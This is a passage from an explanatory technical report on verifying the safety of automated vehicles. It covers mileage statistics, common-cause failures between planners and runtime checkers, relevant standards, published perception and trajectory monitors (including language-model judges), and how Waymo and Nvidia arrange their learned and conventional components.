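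All these figures assume that the fleet has no fatal crashes. If it has one, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the distance at the 2025 death rate grows to about 430 million miles. Measuring the rate takes even longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would require data from 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which their fleet of 100 cars would take about 400 years to drive.

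*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) compares three estimates of the distance needed to prove that automated cars are safer than human drivers. RAND calculated 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement, Volvo 5 billion for 50%, and Mobileye 30 billion for 99.9%. The paper criticises all three for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The criticism doesn't affect RAND's figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated with an exact formula. They used the approximation only for cases with more than 30 failures.

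### Crash counts, prior confidence and bigger fleets

Peter Bishop, a safety specialist, thinks RAND chose an impractical measure and suggests counting all crashes instead of deaths (*How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, 2016). Seat belts and airbags will still prevent most crashes from becoming fatal, and crashes are so common that about a million miles would be enough. A hundred cars could cover that distance in a year by driving 10,000 miles each. Kalra and Paddock agree that a few million miles could be enough for crashes and injuries, if the cars performed perfectly.

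But Bishop's proposal works only if driverless crashes are fatal about as often as crashes involving human drivers. A car that almost never scrapes a bumper but occasionally fails to brake for a pedestrian would do very well on his measure. Seat belts and airbags don't protect pedestrians, as the Tempe crash illustrates.

Another objection, from a contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, is that companies take abundant precautions before a car drives anywhere, so the realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence they already have. This is a fair criticism of RAND's method, which ignores everything about the car except its record. But the earlier confidence needs a basis. Engineers can review the code of conventional software and sometimes prove properties of it. Ullrich and colleagues write that formal proofs of safety cannot be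 expected for complex AI at this stage, and that fine-tuning a network changes its parameters and so invalidates earlier proofs. Rare failures are equally hard to test for in all software, but with learned software there is less other evidence to make up for that difficulty.

Salako and Muhammad work on statistical methods that combine prior confidence with operating records. They show that failure records that don't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers can mislead even an assessor who tries to be cautious. They also describe a proposal to deploy cars in stages, where safe driving in each stage justifies making the next one slightly larger.

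Testing in simulation is faster than test driving, but the International Transport Forum warns that scenario tests give less assurance about rare cases because data on them is scarce. Manufacturers may also tune their software to a known set of scenarios, so the Forum recommends continually updating the scenarios and randomising some.

The objection that has gained the most force since 2016 is that fleets are now much larger. Google's fleet had then driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Apollo Go alone has since logged over 240 million kilometres, or about 150 million miles. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving at the pace RAND assumed would cover 275 million miles in five months. Companies can therefore now drive far enough to compare their fatality rates with the human average, but only by first putting large numbers of cars on public roads, and the software will probably change several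 times along the way.

An average can also hide particular dangers. In a December 2025 message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman argues that safety involves much more than a net failure rate. He mentions negligent driving and the transfer of risk from one group to another. For example, a fleet might prevent many passenger deaths but hit more cyclists. He also objects to comparing low-risk driving with human averages that include high-risk conditions.

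The first premise is too strong. A more defensible claim is that a company can't test a new version of a learned system enough before wide release to show that it seldom makes fatal errors.

### Verifying the checker

Sha measures a program's complexity by the number of states that engineers have to check. By this measure, the stopping-distance equation is far simpler than a network with millions of parameters, so the second premise is true in this sense.

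However, engineers can prove only conditional claims about the checker. They can show that it will reject every trajectory that passes within a metre of a listed object, but they cannot use the same method to show that the list is complete or that the tyres will provide the assumed deceleration. If the checker needs a neural network to locate pedestrians, it still depends on the part that is hardest to verify.

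Simplicity also makes a checker stricter. A simple checker might draw a large rectangle around every obstacle and keep the car out of it, which could stop the car from entering an alley only slightly wider than the car. Engineers can replace the rectangles with more accurate shapes and add exceptions for slow driving, but every refinement gives them more to verify. After enough refinements, the checker may be nearly as complex as the planner.

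Proofs about the code also don't show what share of real errors the checker misses, so engineers need to test it on errors. The formula for failure-free miles applies here too. A checker has to catch about 3,000 dangerous errors in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. A planner that makes one dangerous error every 10,000 hours would need about 30 million hours of driving to produce that many. Engineers can insert errors deliberately, as Koopman and Wagner recommend for testing rare cases, but artificial errors may be easier to catch than real ones.

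Even classifying the checker's decisions is difficult. If it brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad explain that analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, including how other road users would have reacted, and that the result depends on the model used.

Still, a simple checker has an advantage over testing. Engineers interviewed by Saeeda and Abraham complained that companies retrain models faster than they can update the tests, but a checker that tests every trajectory for collisions can stay the same when the company retrains its planner. Similarly, the guarantee in Sha's sorting system holds whichever fast program the company installs. The checker loses this advantage if engineers design it around the known weaknesses of one version of the planner.

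### When both fail together

Suppose a planner makes 0.0001 dangerous errors per hour, or one every 10,000 hours, and the checker misses 1 error in 1,000. If the misses have nothing to do with what caused the planner's error, the rate at which errors get through is:

0.0001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001 per hour

With a checker, the car would make one error every 10 million hours. At 25 miles per hour, that is one every 250 million miles, compared with one every 250,000 miles without a checker.

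Now suppose that 5% of the planner's errors have a cause that also defeats the checker. The checker misses all of these, plus 1 in 1,000 of the rest:

0.0001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) = 0.0000051 per hour

The rate is about 50 times higher than before. The numbers are invented, but the table shows how strongly the result depends on the share of errors that cause both to fail.

| Share of planner errors that also defeat the checker | Average time between errors that get through |
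|---|---|
| None | 10 million hours |
| 0.1% | 5 million hours |
| 1% | 910,000 hours |
| 5% | 196,000 hours |
| 20% | 50,000 hours |

A *common-cause failure* is a single fault that defeats both a system and its backup. An example is a pedestrian who is missing from the list of detected objects. The planner steers the car towards that person, and a checker that uses the same list finds no conflict.

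When 5% of errors are shared, making the checker better at catching the rest has little effect. If it missed only 1 in 10,000 of those instead of 1 in 1,000, the overall rate would fall by less than 2%, whereas halving the shared errors would almost halve it. A company would therefore gain more from giving the checker its own sensor, or a different method of detecting objects, than from refining its equations. The 19 perception specialists interviewed in Sweden gave similar advice about redundancy.

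Even in the 5% example, the car makes about one-twentieth as many dangerous errors with a checker as without one, so the checker is still useful. Shared failures are mainly a reason not to multiply the two rates and present the result as proof of safety.

The multiplication is valid if engineers measured the miss rate on the planner's real errors, because that rate already includes the effect of any shared causes. Using artificial errors makes the result misleading. If an engineer tests the checker by bending a good trajectory towards a pedestrian, the pedestrian is still on the list, so the test excludes the most important failures, those in which the pedestrian is missing from it. Real errors are better evidence, but collecting 3,000 of them would take the 30 million hours of driving that the checker was supposed to make unnecessary, so it is much harder to prove how much a checker improves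 safety than to improve safety with one.

### False alarms and the case for data alone

A checker can also cause harm. Suppose it wrongly stops the car once every 1,000 hours, and one such stop in 10,000 leads to a dangerous collision from behind:

0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.0000001 per hour

The checker happens to cause danger at the same rate as errors get through when the planner and checker fail independently. If the planner alone makes 0.0001 dangerous errors per hour, the checker prevents about a thousand times as much danger as it causes. This advantage would shrink if the planner became much better.

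This gives some support to the claim that enough data will make checkers unnecessary. If more training reduced the planner's errors to 0.0000001 per hour, a checker with this false alarm rate could at best prevent as much harm as it caused. Every mistaken stop would also annoy passengers and delay traffic.

It is hard to know when a planner has become that good, because only its performance in situations outside its training data shows how good it is. Without a checker, a company would need about 30 million hours of driving without a dangerous error, or 750 million miles at 25 miles per hour, to support the claim that its planner is good enough. If it then retrained the planner, it would have to work out how much of that evidence still applied.

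Ullrich and colleagues want data to be the basis for assuring the safety of AI throughout its life, because engineers build their assumptions into the training data and need data to test them. They still advise continuous monitoring of safety-critical systems, because road conditions may stop matching those assumptions.

Even a company with excellent records would have to consider how its planner fails. If its rare errors are brief misjudgements near obstacles that sensors detect easily, a simple checker could prevent most of them with few drawbacks. If nearly all of them involve objects that no sensor detects, the checker will mostly add false alarms. Total mileage doesn't distinguish between these cases.

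### What the standards require

Five sets of standards or rules are particularly relevant to AI in automated vehicles. The descriptions of the first four come mainly from Salako and Muhammad.

| Standard or rules | Concern | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Danger from malfunctioning electronics and software | Rate each hazard and supply evidence down to individual software components |
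| ISO 21448 | Danger from a system that works as designed but is not good enough | Take measures in design, verification, validation and operation |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in vehicle safety systems | Build a convincing safety argument for the AI |
| ANSI/UL 4600 | Readiness of autonomous systems for deployment | Present evidence for safety claims so that others can examine it |
| UN rules of June 2026 | Automated driving systems | Drive at least as well as a competent human |

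None of these descriptions includes a requirement for a conventional checker. A company can use one as part of its evidence, and has a practical reason to, because ISO 26262 suits written code better than neural networks. But a company that can make its case without one is apparently free to do so.

ISO 26262 applies if the computer running a pedestrian detector overheats and freezes, while ISO 21448 applies if the computer works properly but the detector misses a pedestrian in fog. A duplicate computer helps only with the first problem, but a checker with its own sensor might help with both.

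ISO 26262 rates hazards by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. The control rating fits driverless cars badly because they have no driver to take over. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that the standard was written for cars driven by humans. ISO 26262 is not a law in the United States or the European Union, and experts disagree about its exact legal effect.

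ISO/PAS 8800 deals most directly with learned components. ISO published it in 2024 as a "publicly available specification", which it can produce faster than a full standard. In *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) explain that the specification covers dangerous outputs caused by how engineers specified or trained a model, rather than by a software bug. They warn that it is risky to wait until such problems appear before adding safety mechanisms to the system's architecture. This supports planning checks early, but the specification mostly sets out what companies must achieve and rarely explains how.

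Companies may not be applying the specification much yet. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed industry professionals and researchers, and found that some knew the specification but their organisations largely lacked formal procedures for following it. The first round had only twelve interviews, so this is only an indication of practice across the industry.

The UN rules, as UN News summarises them, set a performance standard. This leaves the software design open, so a manufacturer could try to meet the standard with or without a separate checker. Proving that a system drives as well as a competent human raises the same statistical problem as before, at least for rare and fatal errors.

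The EU's AI Act uses the term "safety component" for a component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property (Fernández Llorca et al., 2025, *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*). AI in such components can be subject to requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness, although for cars these would come through separate vehicle legislation. In EU machinery law, by contrast, a safety component is something the machine can run without, such as an emergency stop. That definition fits little in an automated vehicle, because almost everything relevant to safety is also necessary for driving. It does fit a checker, since the car could drive without one. But if the checker is purely conventional, the AI Act's requirements may not apply to it, even though they apply to the planner it checks.

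In 2020, Collins Aerospace described work on a standard for monitors that check complex software in unmanned aircraft. The aim was for the US aviation regulator to accept that an aircraft with such monitors was safe enough for its maker to keep improving that software without having the whole aircraft recertified. Carmakers that often retrain their planners would benefit from a similar arrangement, but regulators would first have to decide which dangers the checker must catch and how independent its sensors must be.

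## How the checks work

A checker can test the description of the road that perception produces or the trajectory that the planner chooses. The description is harder to test. During development, it can be compared with boxes that people have drawn around the objects in each image, but on the road, as *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) points out, the software has no record of which objects exist. A checker therefore has to look for indirect signs of an error, such as output that contradicts what perception produced a moment earlier, what another sensor measured, or what engineers know about how people and vehicles move.

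### Objects that vanish, jump or flicker

Real objects move continuously. If a camera records ten images a second, a pedestrian sprinting at 8 metres per second covers 0.8 metres between two images. If engineers allow another 0.5 metres for measurement error, the checker can flag any tracked pedestrian who appears to move more than 1.3 metres from one image to the next. A tighter limit would catch smaller tracking errors, but it would cause false alarms whenever the detector's box shifts slightly.

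Sudden appearances are harder to judge, because a real pedestrian can step out from behind a van. A workable rule might accept new objects at the edge of the sensors' view or beside something that could have hidden them, and flag any that appear in the middle of an empty lane. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes a monitor that flags flicker, where an object repeatedly appears and disappears in successive images. Other monitors in the survey apply clauses of the official highway code as logical tests. Some learn the normal size of bounding boxes in each part of the image from data, so a plausibility check can itself be a learned component.

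Engineers can state such rules precisely in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. A rule might require that any pedestrian detected with a high confidence score in one image is detected again in at least two of the next three, unless they have reached the edge of the image. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that evaluates such rules while a car drives in a simulator.

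A checker can also search for objects that the detector missed. *Failing to Learn* (2017) describes a method in which a tracker follows a patch of the image without recognising what the patch shows. If the detector found a pedestrian in the previous image but not in this one, and the tracker can still follow the patch, the detector has probably missed someone. The method also compares the images from two side-by-side cameras, because detectors often find an object in only one of them even though the images are nearly identical.

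These tests need at least one correct detection to start from, and they have little time to react. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a tracker that drops a stopped car after nine missed detections in a row. Five more misses then lead to a crash. At ten images a second, a checker that reacts only when the tracker drops the car has half a second left. One that reacts to the third miss has another 0.6 seconds, but it will also react to harmless gaps, because detectors often lose an object briefly.

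### Comparing a camera with a lidar

Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, describe a checker that compares two lists of objects, one from a camera and one from a lidar. Each list gives the class, width, height and distance of every object, with a confidence score and the time of the measurement. The checker enforces the requirement that at least two sources of sensor data consistently show every object near enough to matter. It works as follows:

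1. Calculate a region of interest around the car from its speed, steering angle, size, acceleration and braking.
2. Remove all objects outside this region from both lists.
3. If both lists are now empty, report that the sensors agree.
4. Compare every lidar object with every camera object. If their class, distance, width and height differ by less than set thresholds, mark the two as matched.
5. Remove each object once its measurement is older than a time limit. If it is still unmatched at that point, report that the sensors disagree.

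The time limit is necessary because the two sensors deliver measurements at different rates, so a pedestrian may appear on one list slightly before the other. But the limit also delays the alarm. If it were 0.3 seconds, a car at 50 km/h would travel 4.2 metres before the checker reported a pedestrian whom only the lidar had detected.

Aslam and colleagues tested the checker on a stationary one-eighth-scale model car on a track of black mats. In one scene, they placed a wooden dummy outside the region of interest, where the lidar detected it and the camera did not. The checker correctly reported agreement, because the dummy was too far away to matter. When they moved the dummy inside the region, still out of the camera's view, the checker reported a disagreement. In the last scene, both sensors detected a traffic light inside the region, and the checker reported agreement.

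The checker was right in all three scenes, which shows that the program works as its designers intended, but not how often it would miss an error or raise a false alarm in moving traffic. The two lists were also not fully independent. Both came from the same type of small neural network, and the distances in both apparently came from the same lidar, so a wrong distance could have affected both lists equally.

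### Lidar returns where the road should be empty

If the perception system classifies a stretch of road as free, the lidar should not detect anything solid there. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea in a checker that finds obstacles without a neural network.

A rotating lidar contains a vertical stack of lasers, each with a slightly different tilt. For each direction, a conventional algorithm called Depth Clustering starts with the point that the lowest laser hits, which it treats as road. It then calculates the slope of the line from each point to the next one up. On a flat road the slope is about 0°. On the back of a van, the next point is directly above the last one, so the slope is 90°. When the slope changes by more than 10°, the algorithm labels that point and all those above it as part of an obstacle.

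The checker then looks for each of these obstacles in the main system's list of objects. If one is missing, it calculates whether the obstacle could reach the car's path within the time the car needs to stop. If so, it brakes the car. The checker does not need to identify the obstacle. Overestimating the distance to an obstacle is the more serious error, because it can lead to a collision, while underestimating it makes the car brake too early.

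Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes that Waymo had recorded. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled obstacles. The researchers left out 5,194 that were too close for the lidar on the roof to detect, and most of the others because they posed no risk of collision, which left 7,565. The algorithm found 7,402 of these, and the researchers examined the other 163 by hand. In 153 cases they blamed an inaccurate label, usually a box larger than the real object. In the other ten, the algorithm had found the vehicle but split it into two parts, so they concluded that it had missed nothing.

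This is a good result, but the designers judged the doubtful cases themselves, and the test counted only missed obstacles, not false alarms. If the 7,565 obstacles were separate trials, the formula for failure-free miles would put the miss rate below about 1 in 2,500. The evidence is weaker than that because the same parked car can appear in many successive measurements.

In a simulation, Bansal and colleagues deleted a stationary car ahead from the main system's list of objects and left the checker to avoid it. They had calculated that the checker could guarantee this at speeds up to 17.7 metres per second (64 km/h), because its simulated lidar could reliably detect the back of a car from only about 21 metres away. Below this speed, the results were the same as for a car that braked from the start. At higher speeds, the car with the checker crashed more often than the car that braked from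 the start.

Bad weather lowers the safe speed because it shortens the lidar's range. Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb is that haze reduces the range to a tenth of its clear-day value and dense fog reduces it to a hundredth. A lidar that reaches 75 metres on a clear day would reach 7.5 metres in haze, and a car with the same braking could then safely drive at no more than about 38 km/h.

Bansal and colleagues cite the Tempe crash among their reasons for building the checker, but the checker would probably not have prevented it. The checker looks for obstacles that the main software has missed, and Uber's software had detected the woman but wrongly predicted where she would go.

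### Unfamiliar inputs

Neural networks are more likely to fail on inputs unlike their training data, so some monitors raise an alarm when an input is unusual. SelfOracle, for example, contains a network that compresses each camera image and then reconstructs it. Because this network learned from ordinary scenes, it should reconstruct unusual ones badly, and a large error triggers the alarm.

Yu and colleagues tested SelfOracle on 100 of the trajectories they had collected from Alpamayo 1.5, nine of which were unsafe. One version flagged three of the nine unsafe trajectories and 16 of the 91 safe ones. Another flagged none of the unsafe trajectories and three of the safe ones. Yu and colleagues had adapted the software to their own simulator, so the original may perform better. However, SelfOracle looks for unusual scenes, and a car can also make a fatal mistake on an ordinary street.

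Other monitors examine the activity inside a network. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) built one for a lidar detector. The monitor summarises the activity in the detector's early layers with simple statistics, such as the average and the maximum, and passes the summaries of the last four scans to a small trained network. This network estimates whether the detector has missed an object in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car.

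Engineers can set the monitor to be more or less sensitive. The detector had missed something in 918 of the 6,019 test scans, which makes it possible to calculate how many alarms would be correct:

| Failures caught | Good scans that also trigger an alarm | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 18% |

If a monitor raised alarms at random, 15% of them would be correct, so the most sensitive setting is barely better than guessing. No car could brake at every such alarm. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a supporting signal that takes little computation, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

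The simpler methods they compared it with did even worse. One tested directly for unfamiliar scans by measuring how far each scan's summary was from the most similar scans on which the detector had worked well. When set to catch 95% of failures, it also raised an alarm on 87.4% of the good scans. Another method used the detector's own confidence and did slightly worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because a detector misses more objects in crowded scenes, where it also finds more objects with high confidence.

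### A safe following distance

Checks on trajectories can use the laws of motion. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is a set of formal driving rules that Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, published in 2017. The rules are meant to ensure that a car never causes a collision, although other drivers may still hit it. One of them sets the smallest safe gap to a car ahead:

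*d* = *v* × *t* + *a* × *t*² / 2 + (*v* + *a* × *t*)² / (2*b*) − *w*² / (2*c*)

- *d* is the smallest safe gap. If the formula gives a negative number, *d* is zero.
- *v* is the speed of the car behind, which is the one that applies the check.
- *t* is its response time, the delay before it starts to brake.
- *a* is the most it might accelerate during the response time.
- *b* is the least it will brake afterwards.
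- *w* is the speed of the lead car.
- *c* is the hardest the lead car might brake.

The formula assumes the worst case for both cars. The lead car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind keeps accelerating until its response time is over, then brakes at the lowest rate the rule allows. The first three terms give the distance the car behind travels before it stops, and the last term gives the distance the lead car travels.

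Suppose both cars are driving at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. The response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 metres per second squared, the car behind brakes at 4 and the lead car brakes at 8:

*d* = 20 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5² / 2 + 21² / 8 − 20² / 16 = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres

At this speed, 40.4 metres is a gap of about two seconds, a common rule of thumb for human drivers. If the measured gap is smaller, the car has to brake until the gap is safe again.

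Now suppose perception overestimates the lead car's speed by 2 metres per second. The last term becomes 22² / 16 = 30.25, and the required gap falls to about 35.1 metres. If the real gap is 37 metres, the check accepts it although it is 3.4 metres too short. If the lead car then brakes as hard as the formula allows for, the car behind will hit it at about 19 km/h. The check fails because perception gave it the wrong speed, even though the formula is correct and the program has no bug.

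The assumptions about braking can matter even more. If engineers assume that the lead car brakes at 4 metres per second squared instead of 8, the required gap falls from 40.4 metres to 15.4, nearly five times the effect of the wrong speed. The higher figure is safer, but other drivers will move into the large gaps it leaves, and the car then has to fall back again. The right figure depends on how hard real cars brake and how much risk people will accept, which the formula can't determine.

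### Looking two seconds ahead

RSS checks a trajectory against the worst the lead car could do. Another method is to simulate what will probably happen and look for a collision. Le Large and colleagues describe how the rule-based planner PDM-Closed and the hybrid version of the learned planner FlowDrive do this.

The check simulates every other road user continuing at their current speed and in their current direction, and the car following its planned trajectory. If it finds a collision within two seconds for which the car would be at fault, the planner abandons the trajectory and brakes at 4.05 metres per second squared. It does this only if the car is driving at less than 5 metres per second (18 km/h).

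In Mosaic, which combines the two planners, Le Large and colleagues switched off these checks and replaced them with a shared one. It uses the same two-second prediction but applies at every speed, and its emergency stop brakes at 8 metres per second squared. They then counted the collisions for which the car was at fault in the 1,118 nuPlan scenarios in which other cars react:

| Planner | Check | At-fault collisions |
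|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Original | 25 |
| Hybrid FlowDrive | Original | 25 |
| PDM-Closed | Stricter | 17 |
| Hybrid FlowDrive | Stricter | 15 |
| Both, combined in Mosaic | None | 40 |
| Both, combined in Mosaic | Stricter | 16 |

Adding the stricter check to the combined system reduced collisions by 60%.

Le Large and colleagues changed the speed limit and the braking together, so their results don't show how much each contributed. A short calculation suggests that the check needs both changes. A car travelling at *v* metres per second covers 2*v* metres in two seconds. If it brakes at *b* metres per second squared, it needs *v*² / (2*b*) metres to stop, ignoring any delay before the brakes act. At 4.05 metres per second squared, it can stop within the two-second distance only at speeds up to 16.2 metres per second, or 58 km/h. At 8 metres per second squared, the limit is 32 metres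 per second, or 115 km/h. A check that applied at every speed but kept the gentler braking would therefore detect some obstacles on fast roads too late. Mosaic's check would do the same on a wet road, where the tyres may allow only about 4 metres per second squared.

The check uses a crude prediction in which a car about to turn across the road continues straight ahead until it begins to turn. Le Large and colleagues attribute four of Mosaic's 16 remaining collisions to this prediction and to errors in the recorded perception data. The check also does not cover other dangers, such as leaving the road or driving against the traffic, although Mosaic's cost function penalises both when it compares trajectories.

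### Monitors for models that give reasons

Vision-language-action models allow another check because they also produce text about what the car is going to do, which can be compared with the trajectory. If the text describes stopping and the trajectory continues at full speed, at least one of them is wrong. Yu and colleagues found that trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5 that did not match the text were unsafe far more often than those that did, so they built several monitors to detect mismatches automatically.

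The simplest check is a conventional program with a list of 200 phrases, each linked to a manoeuvre. It uses fixed thresholds for speed, acceleration and curvature to decide which manoeuvres the trajectory contains, and raises an alarm if they differ from the manoeuvres identified from the phrases.

The other monitors use a second AI model, which receives the text and numbers describing the trajectory and scores how well they match from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 triggers an alarm. The best version also uses a detailed map to calculate the car's position relative to the centre of its lane, so that the model doesn't mistake following a bend for changing lanes. Yu and colleagues tested this version with four scoring models. The table shows the results for 100 examples, of which 26 were real mismatches.

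| Monitor | Learned? | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list and thresholds | No | 9 | 13 | 0.002 seconds |
| Lane-aware, Qwen3.5-4B | Yes | 23 | 16 | 30.5 seconds |
| Lane-aware, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Yes | 21 | 7 | 3.75 seconds |
| Lane-aware, Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 21 | 4 | Not measured |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | Yes | 23 | 22 | 0.1 seconds |

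Claude Opus 5.5 gave the best balance, catching 81% of the mismatches and raising false alarms on 5% of the good examples. Even a 5% false alarm rate may be too high, because Alpamayo can produce ten plans a second, which would mean about one false alarm every two seconds. The rate could be lower in everyday driving.

Speed is a more immediate problem, because a car needs the result of a check before it has carried out much of the plan, and 30 seconds is too long to wait. Only the phrase list and Jev 1.14, a model that outputs probabilities instead of text, were fast enough to check roughly every plan, but they also had the lowest overall accuracy of the monitors in the table.

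Waiting for two alarms in a row would remove many false ones. In a test with Qwen3.5-4B, this raised the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88% but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

A mismatch is also an imperfect sign of danger. With each of the four judges, the lane-aware monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe trajectories, but it also flagged 18 to 38 of the 91 safe ones, depending on the judge. For comparison, Yu and colleagues tested a conventional check that ignores the text and raises an alarm if another road user is inside the area the car could reach within two seconds. It flagged four unsafe trajectories and 33 safe ones. The learned monitors did better here, but nine unsafe trajectories are too few to say by how much. They also had an advantage they wouldn't have on the road, because people had already removed the examples in which the text itself was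 unreliable.

Engineers can work out exactly when the RSS formula will reject a gap, but they can't work out exactly what score a language model will give. Using one AI model to check another therefore loses much of the appeal of a sanity check. Such a model may still be useful as an additional warning, especially if it makes different mistakes from the planner.

Simple rules don't always help either. In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a monitor to LMDrive, another vision-language-action model, to detect when the car was about to go in a different direction from the one instructed. The monitor detected no conflicts over 16 simulated routes. It made the driving worse when combined with their method of giving the model better text, such as telling it to turn left but yield to a pedestrian 12 metres away. This was because the monitor also limited the car's control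 commands, which cut short evasive manoeuvres.

### After a rejection

When a trajectory fails a check, the least disruptive response is to use another plan. In Mosaic, at least one planner's trajectory failed the collision check in 0.70% of time steps, but both failed in only 0.12%. So in about five out of six of the time steps with a failure, the car could follow the other planner's trajectory instead of making an emergency stop. This works only if the other planner doesn't make the same mistake and its trajectory passes the check.

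If no plan passes, the car usually brakes. In Mosaic's emergency stop, the car slows down in a straight line, and the system doesn't check this path for collisions. Skipping the check is reasonable for a last resort, because the car has to do something. But a straight line is a poor path on a bend, and Mosaic's other trajectories follow the road. Perception Simplex also brakes when it finds an obstacle on a collision course that object recognition missed. It is designed to limit the car's speed beforehand so that braking is enough to avoid a collision.

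The system can also hand control to a simpler controller that keeps driving, as in Sha's Simplex design. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested this on commands that were safe at the time but would make the trip fail, for example by skipping a required stop or entering a restricted area. Their monitor predicts the consequences of each command several steps ahead. If it rejects a command, a fallback controller stays in the lane and slows down while trying to ensure the trip can still be completed.

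In 108 simulated trips with faulty commands, the share that succeeded rose from 44% to 73%. The monitor detected 59% of the commands that would make the trip impossible. Monitors that checked only for immediate driving dangers detected none of them, because the commands were not dangerous.

A third type of monitor in the same experiment checked whether the car was currently breaking one of the trip's rules. Its detection rate was 41%, but it didn't raise the success rate, as it often intervened too late to save the trip. It also used the fallback about 30 times per trip, compared with about five times for the monitor that looked ahead.

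A more drastic response needs a more reliable alarm. Yu and colleagues found that when their lane-aware monitor reacted only to the lowest score, between 77% and 88% of its alarms were correct, but it caught at most 42% of the mismatches. They suggest this setting for drastic responses, such as a fallback manoeuvre. A more sensitive setting caught nearly all the mismatches, but more than half of its alarms were false, so it would suit only minor responses, such as saving the plan for engineers to review.

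An alarm can also trigger the usual fallback for the car's automation level, which at Level 3 is a handover to a person, according to *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, a survey of perception monitors by Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman. But if a check predicts a collision within two seconds, there isn't enough time for someone to take over, so even a Level 3 car has to start braking by itself.

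## How deployed systems divide the work

Most of the checks described so far come from researchers, who usually publish how their software works and how often it fails. Companies with cars on the road disclose much less, but enough for a rough comparison of which parts of each system were learned from data, which parts engineers wrote, what checks the output and what takes over when the output is rejected.

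### Waymo

According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, one large trained model handles recognition, prediction and planning. Its sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects, and it has to react quickly when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. A slower vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on the road ahead, and this model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route even if the lanes beside the fire are clear. Both parts feed a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories.

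Waymo trains the whole model end to end, so a bad trajectory leads to changes in the parts that recognise objects. Inside the model, the parts exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and the layout of the road in a form that other programs can read. Waymo uses these outputs to check plans while the car drives, run simulations and evaluate the driving afterwards. The full model is too big for a car, so Waymo trains smaller models to imitate it and installs those.

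A separate validation layer then tests every trajectory that the model proposes. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, Waymo says this layer tests plans against hard physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and says it incorporates techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, although these checks seem suited to a conventional algorithm like the stopping-distance equation.

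Waymo, the largest driverless service in the United States, has a separate check on its planner, and at least part of that check is apparently learned. Waymo may have written the limits as equations and used learning only to predict whether a trajectory would break them. A second neural network with its own sensor could be quite independent of the planner, whereas a written rule that relies on the planner's list of objects is not. People who say that AI needs a conventional backup often treat "independent" and "conventional" as the same thing. A learned checker could also be less strict than a simple rule, but engineers can't verify it as strongly.

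It is also unclear how independent Waymo's layer is from the model. The world decoder produces both the trajectories and signals for validating them, and Waymo says that the explicit objects help with validation. If the layer has no other source of information about the road, it misses whatever the model misses. Waymo doesn't mention a separate perception system for the layer in either post.

Waymo also doesn't explain what happens after the layer rejects a trajectory, except that the layer acts as a "hard backstop". The car might follow another trajectory, as Mosaic does, or it might brake. Either way, the ADS performs the fallback itself, as Level 4 requires.

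Waymo has another AI system, the Critic, which searches recordings and simulations for bad driving. This helps engineers improve later versions, but the Critic can't stop a car from carrying out a bad plan, so it does not replace the validation layer.

### Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz

In January 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia described its driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA as two "stacks", or complete sets of software, that run in parallel. An end-to-end AI stack does the core driving, and a classical safety stack provides redundancy and guardrails.

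The car needs some way to choose between them. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts of the company's full system. Uber's test car in Tempe lacked such a part, which was one reason Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking.

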